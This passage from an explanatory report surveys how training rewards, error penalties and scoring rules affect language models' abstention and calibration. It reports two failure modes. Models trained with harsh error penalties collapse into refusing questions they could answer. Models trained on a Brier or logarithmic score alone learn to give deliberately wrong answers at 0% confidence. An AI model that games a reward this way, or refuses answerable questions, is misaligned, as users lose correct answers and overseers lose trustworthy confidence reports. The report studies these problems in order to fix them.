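Stating a high penalty did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative average scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could follow open rubrics well and still misjudge how much an error matters to a user who doesn't state one.

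### Three-way rewards

The open-rubric study changed only the prompts, whereas Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a penalty for errors. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.5.

They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

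Suppose the model writes two responses to the library question, a wrong date and "I don't know". A correctness reward gives both the same score, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward makes "I don't know" more likely and the wrong date less likely.

Wei and colleagues compared this reward with a two-way version that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. After GRPO's normalisation, the two-way version is equivalent to the ordinary correctness reward. The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. Almost all the remaining responses are abstentions.

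| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, but without documents it also produced more wrong answers than the untrained model. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half in every row but also reduced right answers. For Llama with documents, right answers fell by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9 points compared with the two-way reward, which is a good trade at a threshold of 0.5.

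A fixed reward of 0 for abstaining is the same for easy and hard questions. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward that varies with $\hat p$, the share of the model's attempts at a question that are right. Abstaining earns $1-2\hat p$, which falls from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when all succeed. Attempting an answer earns $2\hat p-1$ on average, so the two are equal at $\hat p=0.5$, the same threshold as with the fixed reward. The varying reward strengthens the incentive to abstain below that threshold and to answer above it.

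### When a model stops answering

A higher penalty can make training fail in the opposite way, with the model declining everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens. Write the model's probability of answering a question as $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number the model computes and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If an error costs $\lambda$ points, answering earns $m(q)=q-\lambda(1-q)$ on average. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the training update to $v$, is

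$$\sigma'(v)\,m(q),\qquad \sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big).$$

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. If the model rarely answers a question, training includes very few examples of the reward an answer would receive.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model fades along with the reward's gradient, so developers can't rely on it to prevent this. If the starting model had the value $v_0$, the penalty pulls $v$ back with a force proportional to $\sigma'(v)(v-v_0)$, which contains the same vanishing factor, $\sigma'(v)$.

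Penalties can also lead a model to stop answering questions it usually gets right. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of being correct on half the questions and a 0.2 chance on the other half. A correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5, so the threshold for answering is about 0.82. On average, answering earns 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But the same parameters influence the model's decisions on both kinds, and at first it may be poor at telling them apart. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to answer fewer questions of both kinds. By the time the model could learn which questions are easy, its updates have become tiny.

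The average reward rises from −1.5 towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve does not show the problem. With a penalty of 1, answering every question would earn 0.1 on average in this example, and the model would not stop answering.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using trivia questions. The model had to begin each response with a token marking either an answer or a refusal. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

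A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, which suggests that the hard questions caused the collapse.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed by step 10. The model refused almost everything for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, with the median returning to 1.0. So the collapse is not always permanent, but a shorter run would have ended before the recovery.

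The researchers tested only one model family and did not test refusals in the model's own words. They also chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, as their theory requires. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its training data probably did not meet this condition. That may not fully explain it, though. Without documents, Llama was right on only about 40% of the test questions from one of the benchmarks, and the three-way reward still did not make it stop answering. If the training questions were about as hard, something else must have prevented the collapse.

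One proposed fix is to remove abstention from training, so that the model gets feedback on every answer. The model answers every question and states its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and scores the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. Abstention happens only when the model is in use, when the developer discards answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

In the 1.5B model, this raised the share of answers confident enough to keep from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model kept 98% of its answers and reached 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a linear function of the model's internal state, so the results do not show that the model would write an equally useful probability beside its answer.

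### When the penalty cancels out

GRPO can also erase the size of the penalty. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a question, of which 15 are abstentions and one is a wrong answer that costs $\lambda$ points. The average reward is $-\lambda/16$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{15}/16$, so the wrong answer's advantage is

$$\frac{-\lambda+\lambda/16}{\lambda\sqrt{15}/16}=-\sqrt{15}\approx-3.9 .$$

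The penalty $\lambda$ has cancelled out. A single right answer among 15 abstentions would have an advantage of +3.9. When answers are rare, GRPO therefore trains the model as if the penalty were 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 0.5. If the developer chose a penalty of 4.5, the model would still learn to answer questions it has a 0.6 chance of getting right, even though such answers lose 1.2 points on average under the intended rule. TruthRL did not have this problem because its penalty was already 1.

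The same cancellation makes it hard to train one model to follow whatever threshold a user states. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues produced a model that ignored the threshold. When a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend on how many responses earned each reward, not on the size of the gap between them. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

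He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. A few high-threshold questions could then dominate training, because the penalty for an error is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. To control this, they multiplied all the rewards for a threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$. Because this factor is positive, it does not change when answering has a positive expected reward. They raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training, so that by the end a right answer received $1-t$ and a wrong one received $-t$ (0.1 and −0.9 at a threshold of 0.9).

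They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 factual questions, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model's behaviour hardly varied with the threshold when the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, or when they fixed $b$ at 1.

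The training did little harm to the models' ability to answer correctly. When He and colleagues set the threshold to 0, the smaller model got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for the same model trained with an ordinary correctness reward. For the larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

But the smaller model averaged 81% accuracy at a threshold of 0.9, well below the target. The models did worst on obscure facts, which are most like the library date. He and colleagues also averaged a score over all thresholds $t$, giving $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger model scored −0.132, which was better than the −0.309 it scored after ordinary correctness training but worse than the 0 it would have scored by never answering. The smaller model's score was also negative.

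### Error penalties on leaderboards

Benchmarks influence training because developers use them to choose between models and methods. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. This is the three-way reward again, with a threshold of 0.5.

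When the benchmark came out in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13. Scores have since risen sharply. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored 2 points lower on it on average, so easier questions do not explain the rise.

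The ranking depends heavily on the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in those standings, 68%, so its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it failed to get right. Combined with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. One can use these figures to estimate how the two models would score with other penalties:

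| Points lost for an error | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | about 45 | about 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | about 18 | about −130 |

The estimates assume that the models would give the same answers under every rule. If the prompt stated a larger penalty, the models might decline to answer more often.

The standings predate two newer models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, which does not penalize errors.

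The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, does not use the net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% comes from 1 minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. If a model replaces an "I don't know" with a right answer, its accuracy rises, but so does its hallucination rate, because the same number of errors is divided by a smaller total. At Claude Fable 5.1's figures, the two effects roughly cancel, so replacing an abstention with a right answer adds almost nothing to its index score.

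## Calibration before and after fine-tuning

An error penalty helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Pretrained models' probabilities are often fairly good estimates of this. Later training usually makes the estimates worse, though how much they change, and occasionally whether they get worse or better, depends on how researchers measure confidence.

### Token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence

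In the library example, researchers could measure the model's confidence by reading the probability it gives to the tokens of "1931", by asking the question 50 times and counting how many answers name 1931, or by asking the model to state how sure it is. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the first two methods give nearly the same result. They differ for longer answers because the model can express the same date in many sentences, and the date's probability is divided among them.

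A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of four open models after preference training:

| Model | ECE, option probabilities on multiple choice | ECE, agreement among samples on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.142 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.051 |
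| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.074 |

Vicuna has the lowest error in one column and the highest in the other. The two columns also use different questions, which may explain part of the reversal.

### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's pretrained models on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the models assigned to each option's letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated, even on hard questions. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

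"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports a quick test on models trained with RLHF, whose probabilities looked badly overconfident. Flattening the probabilities by the same amount on three benchmarks largely fixed the problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same pattern on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained GPT-4 was "highly calibrated" and the post-trained version much less so, although the report shows this only in charts, without error figures. On average, the two versions did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, but the post-trained version did much better on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

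Most users of commercial models could not see token probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked the models to state their confidence as a number. They compared this with confidence measured by agreement among ten sampled answers. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for agreement. These figures average squared gaps, so they are not comparable with the others here. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was only slightly better, at 0.389 against 0.451. Asking for four possible answers with a probability for each reduced the TruthfulQA error to 0.203, but asking the model to reason first did not help.

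Stated confidence was not always better. On science questions, Claude 1 did worse when it stated its confidence as a number than when the researchers estimated its confidence by counting its sampled answers, and the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. The study compared stated confidence only with samples from the same post-trained model, so it does not show that asking for a number recovers the pretrained model's calibration.

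### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Chatbots receive their input in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this format from the effect of training. They took six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and measured option probabilities on MMLU. The averages were:

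| Version and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027 to ECE. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. With a plain prompt, instruction tuning raised ECE from 0.057 to 0.080 for the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.384 for the smallest Gemma model. In the chat format, this Gemma model got 58% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.42, about the same as if it had given 100% confidence to every answer it chose.

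"Instruction-tuned" here means the version the developer released as an assistant. Such models have usually been through both supervised fine-tuning and some form of training by reward, so these results cannot show which stage made calibration worse.

The models were also asked directly about each of the four options in turn. When the prompt asked whether the proposed answer was true and confidence was measured as the probability of the word "true", average ECE rose from 0.10 in the pretrained models to 0.29 in the instruction-tuned ones in chat format. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, average ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.61.

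Those last figures, which look much worse than GPT-3.5's, come from a different task. Three of every four proposed answers were wrong, so a model that replied "86%" to all of them would have an ECE of 0.61. The chat format also had no consistent effect in this test, lowering the error of the true-or-false method in three of the six models.

Fine-tuning can improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, models that take images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning. On questions about images, calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. Earlier training had already adapted these models to images, so the comparison did not start from a purely pretrained text model.

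### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied agreement among sampled answers in more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the answer as right if that group matched the answer key.

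Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied with a word or a full sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones. The good calibration is surprising because the next-token prediction objective isn't defined in terms of what an answer means.

The explanation goes back to the log loss. Take all the questions on which a model's most common answer has a total probability of $c$, and suppose that this answer is right on a fraction $a$ of them. Now scale the probability of every wording of that answer up or down so that the total becomes $c'$. The average loss changes by

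$$-a\ln\frac{c'}{c}-(1-a)\ln\frac{1-c'}{1-c},$$

which is lowest at $c'=a$. If the model gives its answers 70% and gets 60% of them right, lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. A miscalibrated model therefore has an easy improvement available, and Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining finds such improvements when they are simple enough to learn.

To make this adjustment, the model must be able to predict its likely answers before it writes the first token. The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict also had lower calibration error.

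The condition tends to fail when a model works through a problem in writing, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet written. Pretrained models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions became underconfident. For example, if 60% of a model's samples reach the same answer, its measured confidence is 0.6, even if such answers are nearly always right.

The theory does not guarantee calibration after training by reward, which does not use a log loss. Most instruction-tuned models in the study were overconfident, though on the school mathematics problems they too were underconfident when they reasoned first. In a comparison of Mistral-7B at successive training stages, calibration stayed fairly good after supervised fine-tuning and became much worse after preference training with DPO.

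Agreement also depends on the question's wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that collecting answers to several paraphrases of a question separated right answers from wrong ones better than repeating one wording. A model may answer 1931 every time a user asks when the library "opened" but give other years when asked when it was "founded", so agreement on a single wording can overstate the model's confidence.

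### Training on correctness rewards

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and a correctness reward. The model had already been post-trained, so this experiment measures the effect of further training. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied less from answer to answer.

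These averages do not fit the paper's results for the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model initially solved 27.5% of those problems and had a token-based ECE of 0.461, but an average confidence of 0.88 would have made the ECE at least 0.60. The two sets of figures probably use different problems or formulas. The rise in the averages is good evidence that confidence increased, but weaker evidence of how high it was.

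Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results were less one-sided:

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

The ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence. The model was already very confident, so its accuracy moved closer to its confidence as it got more answers right. Ma and colleagues therefore also report an error that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

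AUROC fell on both measures. After training, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This matters more than the fall in ECE for a user who wants to know which answers to check.

### Why rewards concentrate probability

A reward for being right gives the model a reason to stop spreading its probability over several answers. Suppose the model gives year $j$ a probability of $p_j$, and that among questions it cannot tell apart, year $j$ is right with frequency $q_j$. Its expected correctness reward is

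$$\sum_j p_j q_j .$$

This is linear in the probabilities, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the year with the largest $q_j$. The log loss, by contrast, is lowest when $p_j=q_j$ for every year.

In the library example, suppose 1931 has a 0.3 chance of being right and seven other years have a 0.1 chance each. A model that samples years in those proportions gets an average reward of $0.3^2+7\times0.1^2=0.16$, while one that always names 1931 gets 0.3. Training therefore moves the token probability of 1931 and the agreement among samples towards 100%, even though 1931 has only a 30% chance of being right.

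Ma and colleagues apply a version of this argument to whole responses and conclude that the best policy always writes one particular correct response. That conclusion is too strong, because when several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the same reward. The argument explains why the model stops giving its less likely answers, but it doesn't imply that the model will settle on one wording.

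The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1 and a starting model that matches the true frequencies, the best policy answers 1931 about 76% of the time. A smaller coefficient moves that share closer to 100%.

The argument fits the rise in confidence under GRPO and the damage that DPO did to Mistral, but it does not directly address stated confidence. A model could name 1931 every time and still write "30% sure" beside it, but a reward that checks only the year does not train it to do so. Preference rewards can be worse, since they often favour answers that sound confident. The argument also cannot explain damage that occurs before any reward-based training.

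### Certainty from examples, and a model's own answers

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning alone made several pretrained models' option probabilities on MMLU overconfident.

Each fine-tuning example has a single target answer. The loss on that example keeps falling until the target has a probability of 1, so a model that fits its examples too closely can learn to be nearly certain of its answers. Huang and colleagues add a theoretical explanation, in which fine-tuning makes the model's internal representations of different prompts less varied, and this weakens a bound on its calibration error on unfamiliar material. A weaker bound allows a larger error but doesn't prove that one will occur.

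This seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, in which supervised fine-tuning did little harm. But the two studies used different fine-tuning data, and the Mistral comparison measured agreement among sampled answers, while Huang and colleagues measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. Log loss also favours calibration only on material like the training examples, and multiple-choice exams may be quite unlike helpful conversations.

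Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose another cause, which is that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. They showed each model a question and a proposed answer, placed the answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, by 16 points with the true-or-false method, 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings such as "high".

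Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, and it lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. It may not help the model recognise errors, though. Since three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, anything that lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike would have improved the scores.

This bias also cannot account for most of the harm to calibration from instruction tuning. Researchers read the probabilities of the option letters before the model has given an answer that it could favour as its own. The ECE had also tripled before they applied the chat format. The bias better explains overconfidence when a model assesses an answer already in the conversation.

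### Repairs after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The order of the answers does not change, so the model's top choice stays the same. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 for the RLHF models.

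Temperature scaling works perfectly if training has sharpened all the probabilities in the same way. The library example shows why training often doesn't do this. After training with $\beta=0.1$, the model names 1931 with probability 0.76, and a temperature of about 2.8 restores the original 0.3. On an easier question, where the best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and four others have 0.1 each, the same training raises the best answer's probability to above 0.99. Restoring 0.6 takes a temperature of about 3.8, and a temperature of 2.8 would lower the probability only to 0.74.

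Jin and colleagues measured what happens when the subject changes. They fitted a temperature either on questions like those in the test or on other material:

| Model | ECE without repair | Temperature fitted on similar questions | Fitted on other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

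Temperature scaling improved calibration for all four models on material similar to the data used to fit the temperature. With a temperature fitted on different material, two of the models were calibrated worse than without scaling.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the single temperature with a small model that predicts one for each token. This improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Jin and colleagues instead trained the model itself to answer well while keeping its probabilities as spread out as possible. On unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, this lowered the ECE of all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between runs.

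Label smoothing acts earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. It takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary of $K$ tokens. The correct token's target falls from 1 to $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$, so complete certainty no longer minimizes the loss.

Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, which supports the idea that supervised tuning makes models overconfident. Smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much more than the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. The researchers suggest that small models with large vocabularies cannot concentrate their probabilities as sharply, so smoothing has less overconfidence to correct. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) extended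 the test to other languages, and smoothing lowered the expected calibration error for every combination of model and dataset.

Label smoothing lowers the training target by the same amount for every example. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the target is about 0.9 both for a fact the model reliably gets right and for a date it often gets wrong. Smoothing can therefore lower average confidence without training the model to be less confident specifically where it is more likely to be wrong.

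Smoothing also failed badly when Jin and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on another. Vicuna's ECE, with confidence measured by agreement among samples, rose from 0.14 to 1.0. An ECE of 1 is possible only if the samples always agree and are always wrong, so the model could no longer answer the questions. The other three models also got much worse. The training settings may partly explain these results, since smoothing did no such harm in the studies of instruction tuning.

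A separate model that predicts whether an answer is right can have the same trouble with new material. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a trivia question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poor on other tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of completing stories, the AUROC was 0.61, rising to 0.85 when training included that task. After GRPO training, Ma and colleagues fitted a classifier to statistics of the model's token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.575, well below the 0.749 from the raw probabilities.

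None of these adjustments to token probabilities guarantees that a model's wording will reflect its uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models used expressions of certainty more often than expressions of doubt even at the maximum temperature. A chatbot may therefore still write "It definitely opened in 1931" after a developer recalibrates the probability of "1931" to 0.3.

### What developers report about current models

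There is little public evidence about the calibration of frontier models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These documents report no calibration results for any of the nine, although they give results on dozens of other benchmarks for each. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

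Benchmarks that penalise errors, such as AA-Omniscience, give only partial evidence about calibration, because they do not show whether a model's answers at 90% confidence are right more often than its answers at 60%. Most of the detailed measurements therefore come from open models with far fewer parameters than the leading commercial models, and it is unclear how well the results apply to the commercial models.

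## How proper scoring rules make honest probabilities pay

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence after training has distorted it. Developers can instead make confidence part of the reward. The model writes an answer and its confidence, such as "1931, 30%", and the grader scores both. When an answer has a 30% chance of being right, some scoring formulas give the highest average score for writing 30%, while others give a higher score for writing 0% or 100%.

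### Strict propriety

Write $c$ for the stated confidence, $p$ for the chance that the answer is right, and $o$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule gives a reward $S(c,o)$, so the expected reward is

$$p\,S(c,1)+(1-p)\,S(c,0).$$

The rule is proper if, for every $p$, no report earns more than $c=p$. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less.

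The Brier score is a penalty, so its negative serves as the reward. The proof that it is strictly proper takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[(c-o)^2\big]&=p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\\&=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).\end{aligned}$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and $(c-p)^2$ is zero only at $c=p$. In the library example, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3 and 0.57 for stating 0.9.

The squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between $c$ and $o$, its average would be $p+(1-2p)c$, which is linear in $c$. A model with a 0.3 chance of being right would then do best by stating 0, and one with a 0.6 chance by stating 1. The confidence-adjusted preference reward of Leng and colleagues was also linear and had the same flaw.

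We can speak of the chance that the model's answer is right even though the library opened in one particular year. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once the model has named a year, the answer is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain. In training, $p$ works as the frequency of right answers among questions the model cannot tell apart.

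Two other strictly proper rules are common. The logarithmic score is

$$o\ln c+(1-o)\ln(1-c),$$

and the slope of its expected value is $(p-c)/\big(c(1-c)\big)$, which is positive below $p$ and negative above it. The spherical score is

$$\frac{oc+(1-o)(1-c)}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c)^2}}.$$

Its expected value is the dot product of the vector $(p,1-p)$ with a vector of length 1 in the direction of $(c,1-c)$. It is largest when the two point the same way. Here are the average rewards for an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right:

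| Rule | States 0.3 | States 0.9 | States 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (negative) | −0.21 | −0.57 | −0.69 |
| Logarithmic | −0.61 | −1.64 | −3.23 |
| Spherical | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1, while the other two level off. The logarithmic score is also more practical when there are many possible outcomes. According to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024), it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what actually happened. Pretraining can therefore use it without computing a probability for every other text that might have appeared.

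### The convex curve behind each rule

Leonard Savage in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery more generally in 2007, described all proper rules at once. Let $G(p)$ be the average reward of a forecaster who reports $p$ honestly. A rule is proper exactly when $G$ is convex (it curves upwards, like a bowl) and the rewards come from its tangent lines. For a smooth $G$,

$$S(c,1)=G(c)+(1-c)\,G'(c),\qquad S(c,0)=G(c)-c\,G'(c).$$

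For a fixed report $c$, the expected reward is $G(c)+(p-c)\,G'(c)$, a straight line in the true chance $p$ that touches the curve $G$ at $p=c$. A convex curve never drops below its tangents, so an honest report has at least as high an expected reward as any other, and a strictly higher one if the curve has no straight stretches. Conversely, every proper rule gives a convex $G$, because $G(p)$ is then the maximum of a set of straight lines, one for each possible report, and such a maximum is always convex.

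Any strictly convex function yields a strictly proper rule. The Brier score comes from $-p(1-p)$, the logarithmic score from $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, and the spherical score from $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$.

All three curves are lowest at $p=0.5$ and highest at 0 and 1, so a forecaster scores highest when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

### Deliberate errors

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can affect the outcome it predicts. It chooses an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is correct, so it can choose one that is certain to be wrong.

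Under the Brier score alone, a model can earn the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and assigning it a probability of 0%. "The library opened in the year 12, 0%" earns 0, while "1931, 30%" earns −0.21 on average. Even an answer with a 0.95 chance of being right averages −0.05. The logarithmic score has the same problem. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model's accuracy fell almost to zero when it was trained on either score alone.

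Damani and colleagues repair this by adding the correctness reward to the Brier term:

$$R=o-(c-o)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The best report is still $c=p$, and it now earns $p^2$, which rises with the chance of being right. For the library question:

| Response | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1931, stated at 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1931, stated at 0.9 | −0.27 |
| Another year with a 0.1 chance, stated at 0.1 | 0.01 |
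| A deliberate error, stated at 0 | 0 |

The model scores highest by giving its best answer and reporting its honest confidence in it. If the grader treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer with confidence 0, abstaining also scores 0, so the model should always name a year and let the user decide whether 30% confidence is enough.

This reward gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. An ordinary correctness reward adds 0.1 in both cases.

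The repair also depends on how heavily the developer weights the Brier term. Suppose a developer who cares a lot about calibration doubles it. The honest optimum becomes

$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1),$$

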